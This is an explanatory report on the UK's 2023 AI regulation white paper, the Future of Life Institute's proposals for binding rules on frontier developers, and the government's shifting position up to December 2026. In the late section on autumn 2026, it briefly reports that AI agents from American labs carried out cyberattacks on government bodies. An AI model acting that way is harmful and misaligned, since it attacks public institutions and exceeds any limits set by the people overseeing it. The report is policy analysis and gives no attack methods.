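# The Future of Life Institute and the UK's 2023 white paper on AI regulation

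## What did the UK government propose in March 2023?

On 29 March 2023 the UK government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper, which is a document that sets out policy before ministers decide whether to legislate. The government proposed to have existing regulators oversee artificial intelligence, using a common set of principles without the force of law. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) consulted the public on the plan for twelve weeks, until 21 June. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was among the organisations that wanted stronger regulation that year. It argued for binding rules on the developers of the most powerful AI models and for legal liability when AI causes harm.

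FLI is a US non-profit that works on fundamental threats to human existence, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which FLI dates 22 March, a week before the white paper, reached a wide public. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explained that FLI did not want to ban all AI research or systems already on the market. Elon Musk, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio signed the letter. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), from Bengio's institute Mila, dates his signature to 29 March, the day the white paper came out. FLI now counts more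 than 31,000 signatures. The letter also listed what governments should put in place in the meantime, including liability for harm caused by AI and new regulators dedicated to AI, though British ministers turned down a dedicated AI regulator that same month.

### Principles without a statute

The government had outlined its approach in a July 2022 policy paper, which drew comments from more than 130 organisations and individuals. Its starting point was that rules should depend on what people use AI for. In one of the white paper's examples, a chatbot that sorts customer requests for an online clothes shop does not need to be regulated in the same way as a similar chatbot used in medical diagnosis. Ministers avoided a legal definition of AI for much the same reason. They described it by two traits: adaptivity, meaning that a system learns patterns in data that people often cannot easily discern,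 and autonomy, meaning that some systems can make decisions without a human's continuing control.

Existing regulators would then apply five principles across the economy:

- Safety, security and robustness. AI systems should work reliably and securely throughout their lives, and those responsible should keep identifying and managing the risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability. People should be able to find out when and why an organisation uses AI and how the system reaches its decisions, to a degree that fits the risk.
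- Fairness. AI systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
- Accountability and governance. Organisations should oversee the supply and use of AI effectively, with clear lines of responsibility.
- Contestability and redress. People should be able to challenge a harmful decision or outcome, where appropriate.

The government qualified that right to challenge, adding that its approach "will not create new rights or new routes to redress at this stage".

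Each regulator would decide how the principles applied to its sector, publish guidance, and enforce them where its existing powers allowed. Regulators with overlapping responsibilities, such as for software that shortlists job applicants, would write joint guidance. Ministers thought a new AI regulator would cause confusion and would conflict with existing regulators' work. They also put off new legislation because they feared that onerous requirements would hold back innovation and slow the government's response to the next technical change.

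Some regulators had already told the government that they lacked a statutory basis for considering the principles. In response, ministers said they expected to introduce a statutory duty for regulators to have due regard to the principles, after a trial period and "when parliamentary time allows". The duty would bind only regulators, not companies. A regulator would have to show that it had taken the principles into account, but it could still decide that its sector needed no action. Ministers also reserved the right to drop the duty if their monitoring suggested that regulators were managing without it.

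Ministers kept some jobs for central government. Officials would monitor whether the framework was working, keep a register of AI risks across the whole economy, scan for new developments and look for conflicts between regulators' guidance. They would also advise businesses, inform the public, keep the UK's approach compatible with those of other countries, and support a "sandbox", a scheme in which regulators help firms bring new products to market. The team monitoring risks would also cover improbable but very damaging events, and ministers gave existential risk from artificial general intelligence as an example. The white paper therefore included the danger that most concerned FLI, as something to monitor. If the team found a risk that no regulator covered, it could suggest a remedy, such as changing a regulator's remit, but ministers did not propose giving it any powers over companies.

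It was doubtful whether the regulators could do this work. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, concluded in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) that many of them would lack the power to make companies that build or use AI follow every principle. It also noted that the government had not explained how the principles would work in sectors without their own regulator. It recommended, among other measures, a statutory duty and a new capacity to act on developers before harm occurs. The institute cited its own survey, in which 62% of people in Britain said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI. People tend to favour laws in surveys, so this is limited evidence, but it is relevant because ministers had justified their scheme partly as a way to build public trust.

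### Foundation models and legal responsibility

Regulation by sector suits an AI system with one purpose much better than it suits a foundation model, which is trained on very large amounts of data and which other companies can adapt to many tasks. The large language models behind chatbots are the best-known kind. Ministers acknowledged in the white paper that large language models were unlikely to fall directly within any single regulator's remit, and that a defect in one model could quickly affect every product built on it. They also observed that only a small number of organisations develop foundation models, which might have been an argument for regulating those organisations directly. But they concluded that specific regulatory action "would be premature" and risked stifling innovation. Large language models would instead be a core subject for the monitoring and risk teams, and voluntary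 technical standards and independent testing would support this work.

The white paper suggested that the government could track the computing power, or compute, that developers use to train a model, since this is easier to measure than data or talent. It said such tracking "could involve statutory reporting requirements for models over a certain size". This was the closest it came to proposing a legal duty for developers of foundation models, and it offered the
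 requirements only as an example. It added that compute might become a poorer guide to who holds powerful models if developers increasingly released their work as open source, for anyone to use.

Ministers thought legal responsibility for AI should lie with those in the supply chain best able to identify, assess and mitigate the risks, but judged it "too soon to make decisions about liability". They were concerned that businesses that only use AI might avoid it if they were held liable, and that giving foundation model developers too much responsibility for what third parties do with their models "would hamper innovation". Some existing laws already divide such duties. Data protection law distinguishes the controller, who decides how and why to use personal data, from the processor, who handles the data on the controller's behalf. Ministers thought it unclear how duties under the AI principles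 would map onto such roles. They said they would consult technicians and lawyers, and might amend the law later.

Some respondents had already complained in 2022 that the earlier policy paper contained no position on liability, and some wanted to focus responsibility on foundation models, which larger organisations often build, to relieve smaller companies. The government replied that regulators were best placed to begin allocating liability in their own sectors. That is hard to reconcile with its admission that a large language model probably falls within no single regulator's remit.

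The consultation put both subjects to the public. On foundation models, DSIT asked:

- what specific challenges these models, including open-source ones, would "pose for regulators trying to determine legal responsibility for AI outcomes" (question F1);
- whether respondents agreed that "measuring compute provides a potential tool" for governing them (F2);
- "Are there other approaches to governing foundation models that would be more effective?" (F3).

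On legal responsibility, it asked:

- what difficulties regulators might meet in applying the principles to "different AI applications and systems", and how the framework could address them (L1);
- whether applying the principles through existing law would "fairly and effectively allocate legal responsibility for AI across the life cycle" (L2.1), and "How could it be improved, if at all?" (L2.2);
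- how businesses that develop, use or sell AI "currently manage AI risk including through the wider supply chain", and how the government could help (L3).

Anyone who wanted binding rules could also argue for them in response to question 8, which followed the question on the due-regard duty: "Is there an alternative statutory intervention that would be more effective?"

### A bank loan as a test case

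Suppose an American company trains a foundation model. A British software firm adapts it to score loan applicants, and a UK bank uses the scores to decide who gets credit and on what terms. The scores are too low for applicants from one ethnic group because of a pattern the model learned in its original training. The government used biased credit scoring as one of its examples of AI risk, but did not include the supply chain.

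Every relevant regulator has authority over the bank. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how it treats customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises its financial soundness. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law on its handling of applicants' details. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) enforces the Equality Act 2010, which bars lenders from discriminating directly or indirectly, as the barristers' chambers 42BR explain in *Mortgage Lenders Beware*. In the white paper, ministers expected the FCA, ICO and EHRC to issue joint guidance for consumer-facing financial services. For the bank, the scheme would probably have worked much as they intended.

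The software firm is harder to regulate. If it handles applicants' personal data, the ICO can act against it. The financial regulators reach it mostly through its customer. According to a legal briefing on JD Supra, the PRA's outsourcing policy makes the regulated firm responsible for managing risks from its suppliers. Ministers suggested that the FCA and the EHRC could promote technical standards against bias to the makers of scoring models, though such standards are generally voluntary.

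The American developer does not lend money, has never seen the applicants' data, and may have no contract with the bank. The powers of the FCA and the PRA depend on financial activities, and training a general-purpose model is not one. The ICO is the regulator most likely to have power over the developer, because UK data protection law can apply to a foreign company that offers services to people in the UK or monitors their behaviour. Personal data in the training set might give the ICO grounds to act, but the case would concern the people in that data, who might not be the rejected applicants.

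The government's plan would not have closed this gap. Ministers did not intend to extend any regulator's remit, and they warned in a footnote that a regulator that tried to enforce a principle beyond its remit could face a legal challenge. They also proposed no change to the reach of existing law abroad. A duty to have due regard to the principles would have guided how the FCA used its existing powers without giving it new ones. The bank would therefore be responsible for a fault it could neither see nor repair, and its contract with the software firm would be its only means of passing the complaint up the supply chain.

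Financial regulators have since gained a possible way to oversee AI developers. Under a regime for "critical third parties", they can supervise outside suppliers on which the financial system depends. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported in *FCA: AI providers could face UK financial services regulation* that the FCA has confirmed that AI providers could qualify, and that the regime could cover problems such as data bias in a model that many firms share. When another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, later reviewed the rules on AI in finance, no company had yet been designated.

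### What happened before the consultation closed

The government's emphasis shifted while DSIT was collecting responses, and the Foundation Model Taskforce is the best example. Ministers had announced it in March to build British capability in foundation models. On 24 April, in *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the government gave it its first funding, for infrastructure and public service procurement. The announcement presented safety largely as a way to give businesses and the public the confidence to adopt the technology.

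On 24 May, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), records that they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", and voluntary measures the labs were considering. On 7 June, a week after dozens of experts compared the danger from AI to that from pandemics and nuclear weapons, the government announced in *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* that Britain would hold an international meeting on AI safety that autumn. The agenda would include "frontier" systems, the most advanced models. On 18 June, three days before the consultation closed, the government named the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair of the Taskforce. According to the press release, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, safety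 research was now a key focus for the coming months, and AI companies had promised the Taskforce early or priority access to their models.

For developers, this meant far more attention from government but no new legal obligations. The consultation was still based on the March text, so anyone who replied in mid-June was commenting on a document in which ministers called action on foundation models premature, while the prime minister was organising a summit about the risks of the most advanced ones. In its *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, remarked on how much had changed since March, but welcomed the government's recognition that foundation models might need different regulation from AI built for a single sector.

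DSIT received 409 responses and spoke to 364 people at workshops and meetings, according to its consultation page, *AI regulation* (2023). Ministers had promised to reply within six months of the white paper but took more than ten, publishing their response on 6 February 2024. In it, they considered binding requirements for the developers of the most capable models.

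## What did the Future of Life Institute ask the UK to do?

FLI made its clearest requests to the British government in September 2023, almost three months after the consultation closed. It is uncertain whether FLI also responded to the consultation, because neither FLI nor DSIT appears to have published a submission. A call for binding obligations and legal liability would be consistent with FLI's other papers that year, but no public text shows that it made one to DSIT in June.

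### Did FLI answer the consultation?

The UK Government listed 207 respondents in Annex B of its February 2024 consultation response, and FLI is not among them. But the list covers only those who used the online survey and accepted its privacy terms. DSIT analysed 209 online submissions, two of which gave no name, and another 150 sent by email, whose senders it did not name.

At least three organisations that reported sending a response are also missing from Annex B. They are CLTR, Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, which posted its *Written evidence submitted to Office for Artificial Intelligence on AI regulation* (2023) on 27 June, and Campaign for AI Safety, which reported in *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* that it had responded on 20 June. All three presumably responded by email, and FLI could have done the same, so its absence from the list does not show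 that it sent no response. FLI staff could also have given their views in person at one of DSIT's 19 roundtables, which 278 people attended. DSIT named the organisations that helped to arrange the roundtables, but not the people who attended.

FLI's own newsletters are slightly better evidence. *Progress on the EU AI Act!* (Jones, 2023), sent on 31 May with three weeks of the consultation left, covered European and American AI policy but not the white paper. The first issue after the deadline, *Our Most Realistic Nuclear War Simulation Yet* (2023), sent on 5 July, covered AI policy in the EU, the United States and South-East Asia, and the one British item in its policy news concerned climate targets. Neither that issue nor the next, *Hollywood Talks AI*, mentioned a submission. The August issue, *'Imagine A World' is out today!*, did not mention one either, even though it reported on the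 coming UK summit and on a House of Commons committee that wanted the government to act quickly on AI regulation.

FLI publishes some of its answers to official consultations on its website, including *FLI Response to NIST*, addressed to the US standards body. FLI also says on its *Policy and Research* page that most of its policy work takes place in the United States, the EU and the UN. This makes it somewhat more likely that FLI never wrote to DSIT, though an organisation can send a response without announcing it.

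DSIT's summary of the responses does not show what FLI asked the UK to do either. A few respondents supported moratoriums, bans or limits on foundation models, and others suggested mandatory audits or licences. FLI favoured such measures in 2023, but so did other people, and DSIT did not say who held these views.

### A policy brief from April 2023

While the consultation was open, FLI published *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a detailed paper on what governments should do about advanced AI. It appeared on 12 April, two weeks after the white paper, and FLI revised it a week later. The paper was a companion to the pause letter and addressed policymakers everywhere, so it can't be treated as an answer to DSIT's questions. When asked whether they would work for a six-month pause at the UN Security Council, ministers noted that the pause letter was also "not expressly targeted towards the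 UK or any other government", according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office*.

FLI made seven recommendations in the brief: mandatory audits, control over access to computing power, national AI agencies, liability for harm, protection against model leaks, more money for safety research, and standards for AI-generated content. It repeated most of these in its September paper, often in a single line, so the brief is the better guide to how FLI thought they would work.

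### What FLI asked for in September

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023) is dated 10 September, seven weeks before the summit at Bletchley Park. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, and its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, addressed it to Rishi Sunak and to Michelle Donelan, the minister responsible for the white paper. Much of it concerns the summit, with a draft declaration, possible speakers and plans for a global AI agency.

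FLI made six recommendations to the UK as host of the summit. Five were about running the summit, such as inviting all the major AI powers, including China, and asking companies that attended to submit their safety plans beforehand. The sixth was to bring forward domestic AI legislation, because the risks of AI to society as a whole "cannot be managed by sector or through voluntary guidelines". FLI was rejecting the white paper's two main features, though it did not mention the paper.

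FLI did not specify what a British bill should contain. It set out the measures it wanted elsewhere in the paper, in the draft declaration and in a list of steps for all governments, so they applied to the UK as to any other country. FLI also told governments not to let the "perceived complexity" of AI stop them from acting, since many useful measures do not depend on the details of the technology.

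### Audits before release

FLI wanted independent auditors to examine powerful AI systems before release. The auditors would test for dangerous capabilities, for whether people could control the system, and for what FLI called ethical alignment. Developers could not deploy a system that failed. After release, developers would have to reassess the risks if improvements significantly changed the system's abilities, and withdraw the system immediately if it behaved in an unacceptably dangerous way.

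In *Policymaking in the Pause*, FLI had described the systems it meant as general-purpose models, models trained with large amounts of compute, and systems intended for uses likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing. Accredited auditors would certify a system only if its developer showed that it had taken appropriate measures against the risks and disclosed any that remained. FLI suggested basing the scheme on the "conformity assessments" in the draft EU AI Act, which high-risk systems would have to pass before deployment. It contrasted this with the voluntary American framework, under which an organisation could identify a risk to society and simply accept it.

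Under the white paper, by contrast, testing foundation models was voluntary, and a sector regulator would usually encounter a model only inside a finished product. One example in FLI's brief was a credit-scoring system that discriminates against certain ethnic groups, much like the bank loan case above. Under FLI's scheme, one audit would cover the American company's model and another would cover the British firm's scoring system. The second audit would probably be more useful to the rejected applicants, because a general-purpose model could pass tests for dangerous capabilities and still contain the pattern that lowers their scores.

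FLI also wanted governments to restrict the open-source release of models above certain capability thresholds, and to require strong security against theft. It reasoned that training a powerful model takes enormous computing power, but adapting a finished one for cyberattacks or for designing pathogens may take only consumer hardware. Regulators that supervise the use of AI in their sectors can do little about someone outside those sectors who downloads a model.

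### Computing power and licences

An audit before release happens after the developer has trained the model. FLI thought governments should know about the largest training runs earlier and eventually have the power to refuse them. In the September paper, it proposed that governments first map large concentrations of computing power and the supply chains for AI chips. They would also require developers to report large training runs. Finally, they would license such runs, and developers would have to show that they complied with the required safety precautions.

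Computing power was the obvious thing to control, in FLI's view, because only a few companies could afford enough of it and because only a few suppliers made the equipment. In its April brief it cited an estimate that OpenAI had used about 700% more compute to train GPT-4 than Google had used for the next closest model. The brief also contained more detail on enforcement:

- A developer would get access to large amounts of specialised computing power only after a comprehensive risk assessment, which would also have to consider harm further down the supply chain.
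- Chip suppliers and cloud companies would have to check who their customers were. Some Chinese companies had avoided American export controls by renting computing power instead of buying chips.
- Software built into the chips would alert regulators to large training runs that nobody had authorised.

The white paper had no equivalent beyond a tentative mention of compulsory reporting. Under its approach, regulators would judge AI by how it was used, and a model still in training is not yet being used for anything.

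Half of those who answered DSIT's question about compute thought it an inadequate basis for deciding which models to regulate, and some preferred to assess what a model can do and how people use it. Relying on compute also created a jurisdiction problem. FLI expected each government to monitor the data centres on its own territory, so a British licence would not have covered a model trained in the United States. Audits before release suited Britain better, because Parliament could in principle require them for any model offered to British customers. To address the jurisdiction problem, FLI proposed a global agency to coordinate the rules and help enforce them. It wanted a blueprint ready for a second summit, which it suggested holding in May 2024.

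### An agency, information and liability

FLI asked every government to create a national AI agency that could start enforcement action. It also wanted national authorities to require outside audits of the most capable systems and to limit auditors' conflicts of interest. The April brief recommended a design by the economist Anton Korinek, in which the agency would decide which advanced systems to oversee, for example by how much compute they used or how many people they affected. The agency could then demand impact assessments and reports from developers, act on the risks it found, and publish general lessons for other companies and the public. FLI added a duty to keep records of AI safety incidents.

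Such an agency would have had authority over large language models in every sector. FLI argued that the agency would bring expertise together and avoid a patchwork of rules, but in September FLI did not address ministers' fear that it would conflict with existing regulators. In April, FLI had counted the UK's Office for Artificial Intelligence as an early step towards national agencies. That was generous, because the Office had no regulatory powers over companies. It was the policy team inside DSIT that collected the consultation responses.

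FLI also called for mandatory information-sharing, especially in countries with leading AI companies, so that the agency would know how developers build their models, how much compute they use and what the models can do. Governments would get early access to models for testing. The labs had already promised the Foundation Model Taskforce such access, but they could withdraw a promise more easily than ignore a legal duty. Under FLI's milder draft declaration for the summit, governments would only have encouraged companies to share information with the Taskforce.

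FLI asked governments to adapt national liability law to AI, to discourage company leaders from taking excessive risks. In the bank loan case, this could have given the bank or the rejected applicants a claim against the American developer. FLI did not specify the form of liability in September, but in April it had recommended strict liability, which does not require proof of fault, for developers of general-purpose systems.

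### How FLI's demands compare with the submissions

The comparison is rough because the organisations that answered DSIT in June were responding to set questions about the white paper, while FLI wrote in September for a summit on advanced AI.

CLTR shared many of FLI's concerns but was more willing to work within the government's plan, which it thought showed "real promise". It identified four kinds of risk across the life of an AI system: dangerous capabilities that emerge in development, misuse once a model is widely available, accidents when people deploy it in high-stakes settings, and longer-term harm to society. It wanted mandatory technical standards and best-practice guidelines for all developers, deployers and users of foundation models, and thought these were necessary "now". For the most advanced models, it asked the government only to lay the groundwork for regulation. It also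 proposed a pilot in which leading labs would voluntarily share capability test results and information about their use of compute, to help officials design better-informed rules. FLI wanted the law to require similar information.

The National Taxpayers Union Foundation, a think tank in Washington, was at the other end of the range. In its submission of 21 June, *Consultation Response to the UK Office for Artificial Intelligence*, Nabil (2023) strongly agreed that the government had struck the right balance between innovation and risk. Nabil wanted innovation added to the principles and preferred to let private companies develop norms for responsible AI. For harm caused by AI, Nabil favoured existing law, updated if necessary, over a new legal route. Yet even Nabil supported a statutory duty on regulators and strong central monitoring of risks. The submission did not answer the three questions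 on foundation models, the subject that mattered most to FLI.

Groups that supported legislation did not necessarily support FLI's programme. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy wanted Parliament to make the white paper's principles mandatory, which would have given the existing scheme legal force. FLI wanted rules aimed at the developers of powerful models, wherever their products ended up.

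The UK Government found that many respondents thought foundation models might need their own regulatory approach. Respondents expected audits and evaluations to be effective, and some wanted to make them compulsory. Only a few (on DSIT's scale, less than a tenth of those who answered the question) backed moratoriums, bans or limits. These proportions leave out 84 emailed submissions that did not follow the consultation's questions, although officials read them and used them elsewhere. A general policy paper of the kind FLI usually writes would probably have been among them.

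FLI's proposal for licences was more divisive than its proposal for audits. Industry participants in DSIT's roundtables disagreed about whether licensing foundation models would encourage responsible development or concentrate power in a few established companies. FLI was worried about those companies too. In its September newsletter, *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later*, the first trap it warned the summit's organisers to avoid was letting tech companies write the legislation. But FLI did not explain how smaller developers would cope with the cost of a licence.

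## How did the government answer calls for binding rules on AI developers?

In February 2024 the Conservative government accepted that the developers of the most capable AI models would eventually need binding rules, but declined to introduce any yet. Labour came to power that July after promising to regulate those developers. By early December 2026 Parliament had not passed such a law, and the business secretary was arguing against one.

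### What respondents wanted

DSIT discarded 50 of the written responses as duplicates, blanks or spam, which left 359. Most of these came from businesses, trade associations and trade unions. Some from the creative industries were identical or nearly identical. The UK Government warned that the sample might not represent public opinion.

Over half of those who answered the question agreed that a duty to have due regard to the white paper's principles would clarify and strengthen regulators' mandates. Nearly a quarter said regulators would need more resources and skills to carry it out. About a third wanted additional legislation, often to widen regulators' powers. A couple of respondents thought any duty should fall on companies instead, a view FLI also took in its public papers. Ministers kept to their plan to try the principles without the duty first. Meanwhile, they offered regulators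 £10 million to build their expertise and asked some of them to publish their plans for AI by 30 April 2024.

DSIT did not ask about moratoriums, licences or approval before release. The few respondents who supported these measures raised them in answers to open-ended questions, so the low numbers do not show that most respondents opposed them.

### The gap that ministers acknowledged

In the white paper, ministers called specific action on foundation models premature. Less than a year later, the UK Government explained why regulation by sector might fail for the most advanced ones. It called these "highly capable general-purpose AI", meaning foundation models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. It put powerful models with a narrow purpose, such as those built for biology, in a separate category because an existing regulator was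 more likely to cover them.

Ministers gave the example of a biased model that could lead to discrimination in two unrelated services, healthcare and recruitment. Many regulators struggled to enforce existing rules against the companies that design and train such models. The law usually applied to whoever deployed the system, like the bank in the loan example above.

Ministers concluded that developers of these models had the least clear legal responsibilities in the supply chain, although their systems posed some of the greatest potential risks. They therefore made a case for "targeted binding requirements" on the few companies involved. These might cover risk management, corporate governance, transparency about training data, and action against misuse or unfair bias. Sector regulators would continue to oversee how people used AI.

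Because the definition changes as the technology advances, the government also needed a way to decide which models met it. It suggested combining the amount of compute used in training with the results of tests for risky capabilities. Many respondents had warned that compute thresholds would quickly become outdated, and ministers agreed that compute was an imperfect measure. They preferred to judge a model by its capabilities, but noted that some controls might have to apply before those were known, when compute may be the best evidence available.

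### Why ministers decided to wait

The UK Government argued that rules introduced too early could miss the real risks, become outdated or stifle innovation. It would consider legislation only if:

- existing safeguards were no longer adequate, and ministers had found targeted measures that would reduce the risks;
- ministers were not confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively;
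- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks;
- new rules would significantly reduce risk without unduly harming innovation and competition.

Ministers had already come close to conceding that existing powers were not enough. It was harder to judge whether companies would keep their voluntary commitments. Seven frontier AI companies had published safety policies at the government's request before the Bletchley summit, and leading developers had promised the new AI Safety Institute (AISI) priority access to their systems. If AISI found a dangerous capability, it could discuss safeguards with the developer and involve other parts of government, but it was not a regulator and could not stop a release. Ministers also acknowledged that companies were competing intensely to release more capable systems, and that voluntary arrangements would be much harder to manage if more companies joined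 them.

The risk that rules would become outdated was as much a reason for flexible legislation as for delay. Parliament often leaves technical details to regulations that ministers can update, and the government was already proposing "dynamic thresholds" for deciding which models to cover.

Ministers also listed ten groups of questions to guide their work on future rules. They asked which risks and models to cover, which duties to impose, how to enforce them and whether regulators needed new powers. They also asked whether certain capabilities should trigger controls on open release, at what stage it could be necessary to pause a model's development, and how to avoid barriers for new companies. They planned to consult experts over the summer and publish an update by the end of 2024.

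The Ada Lovelace Institute criticised the delay. Its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, argued that the government should not wait for companies to stop cooperating, or for a scandal like the Post Office's wrongful prosecution of its branch managers, before equipping itself to respond. CLTR, which had called for mandatory standards in 2023, pointed out in June 2024 that the government had no central, up-to-date picture of incidents involving AI. This made waiting riskier, because ministers had said they would act once existing safeguards proved inadequate, and incident reports are one of the main ways to find that out.

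### How the government's ideas compared with FLI's

The UK Government had moved closer to FLI's public position on several measures, but mostly by agreeing to consider them. The table leaves out liability, which raises separate legal questions.

| What FLI asked for in 2023 | What ministers said in February 2024 |
|---|---|
| Independent audits before release, with failed systems kept off the market | They saw an "emerging consensus" on the need to explore testing before release. AISI would test models but could not block them. |
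| Licences for large training runs | They were exploring model licensing and pre-market permits, among other options. |
| Compulsory reports of large training runs | They noted that the United States was beginning to explore this, but did not propose a British version. |
| Limits on the open release of the most capable models | They believed all powerful and potentially dangerous systems should have a thorough risk assessment before release. They had not decided on controls. |
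| A national AI agency with enforcement powers | They kept the existing regulators, with a coordinating team in DSIT, but said binding rules might require new regulatory powers. |
| Compulsory information-sharing with government | AISI would set up voluntary channels. Transparency duties were a possibility. |
| A pause on training the most powerful systems | They wanted to build consensus on whether it would ever be right to pause the development of specific systems. |

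Ministers and FLI agreed most closely on whom to regulate: the few companies that build the most powerful models. They differed on timing and on whether anyone should have the power to stop a model. Even the government's most ambitious options were only for further study, while FLI wanted countries to begin legislating in 2023.

In a footnote, officials cited FLI's pause letter as an example of the "significant interventions" that leading figures had made on how governments should respond to AI. So they knew of the letter, but the citation does not show that it changed the policy. Other respondents had also suggested audits and licences, and ministers had spent the autumn of 2023 discussing advanced AI with other governments and AI companies, so the government could have arrived at the same list of options without FLI.

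### Would licences protect the largest companies?

Participants in DSIT's industry roundtables worried that some forms of regulation would entrench the market leaders. Smaller companies already struggled to afford good commercial datasets, and compliance costs would add to their disadvantage. The UK Government recorded no consensus on licensing.

Ministers' main reply was to keep the rules narrow. If the rules applied only to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, most start-ups would never need a licence. This would protect a business like the British software firm in the loan example, which adapts someone else's model. It would be less help to a company trying to catch up with the leaders, which would need a licence just as it became a serious competitor.

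The fee would probably be a minor obstacle for such a company, since training a frontier model is expensive. Delay and official discretion could do more harm. A regulator might take months to approve a newcomer's training run while established companies kept selling models they had already trained. Audits against published criteria would make this less likely, though a newcomer would still have to pay for them and wait for the results.

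Some participants said that open-source developers could not foresee every use of their code, so making them responsible for those uses would severely limit innovation. Others suggested a licence that allowed open access to only some parts of a system's code, which could preserve some of the benefits of openness. Some also proposed testing new rules in regulatory sandboxes first. These small trials could reveal excessive paperwork, but they would be unlikely to show how licensing affects competition between companies spending billions.

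In the foreword, Michelle Donelan named Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies most likely to need licences, among the supporters of the government's approach. Their support is weak evidence for or against that approach, because a large developer could welcome either light regulation or strict regulation that held back its rivals.

### Labour's promise and the postponed bill

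The July 2024 general election came before the update was due, and neither the outgoing government nor the new one appears to have published it. Labour's manifesto had gone further than the Conservatives, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the King's Speech that month, the new government said it would seek to establish appropriate legislation, but it did not include an AI bill in its programme.

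In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that legislation would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and give AISI more independence from government. In January 2025 ministers accepted a recommendation to keep supporting and expanding the institute, and the following month they renamed it the AI Security Institute. None of this gave it legal power over developers. The Guardian reported that by June 2025 Kyle had postponed the bill in favour of a broader one that would also cover copyright.

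That bill had not become law by the autumn of 2026, when pressure for legislation grew again under a new prime minister, Andy Burnham. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) linked the pressure partly to reports that AI agents from American labs had carried out cyberattacks on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had also resigned over what he described as AI companies' failure to act responsibly.

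Kanishka Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, wrote to a House of Commons committee on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He sounded less open to legislation at that autumn's Labour conference. Breese reported him saying that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could escape human control, so he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

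John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains a model on unlicensed material risks being sued by the owners, but that is not a ban on training. More importantly, British copyright law does little about models trained abroad and sold in Britain. When Getty Images sued Stability AI in the UK over its image generator, Getty dropped its claim about training after accepting that there was no evidence the training had taken place there.

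### New powers, but no general duty

In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) accepted that the government could not "rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks of their technology. He announced stronger cyber defences for government and a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. He also said ministers would consider how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, could better protect essential services.

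Ministers soon tabled an amendment to that bill. According to Smith (2026), in the UnHerd comment piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This went well beyond the voluntary testing of 2024. But FLI had wanted every powerful model to have to pass an independent audit before release, whereas the amendment would let ministers choose when to inspect.

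A cross-party committee of MPs argued for a much fuller set of rules. *Guardrails for growth*, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026, found that the UK had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. AISI had more than 100 technical specialists by then but still depended on companies' cooperation. The MPs pointed out that cooperation did not guarantee that AISI would get access to models before release, or that anyone would act if AISI and a company disagreed about whether a model was safe.

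The committee identified ten gaps, and many of them matched measures that FLI had asked for in 2023:

- statutory powers to gain access to models;
- independent checks on companies' safety claims;
- evidence of safety before release;
- compulsory reporting of incidents;
- power to restrict or halt a model's deployment;
- stronger safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, as when a developer publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that allow others to run it.

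The MPs also wanted better protection for whistleblowers and controls on how developers use models internally before release. They recommended a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, more specific rules, and a global convention on AI safety. As with the 2024 proposals, the overlap does not show that FLI influenced the MPs, since by 2026 the committee could draw on recent incidents and three years of AISI's work.

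### The position in December 2026

The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law on frontier AI in a BBC interview on 6 December. His main concern was that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it regulated their developers, Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*. He opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty and said no country could pass such a law on its own. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quoted him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks disappear. EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) reported that he also defended regulation by sector. Ministers had acknowledged this approach's weakness for general-purpose models in 2024.

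In 2024 ministers said they were waiting because they did not yet understand the risks well enough to write good rules, but Reynolds was now arguing that Britain lacked the power to impose them. Constantin noted that officials also feared AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator. AISI depends so heavily on the companies it tests that ministers hesitate to make access compulsory, because they might lose the access they have.

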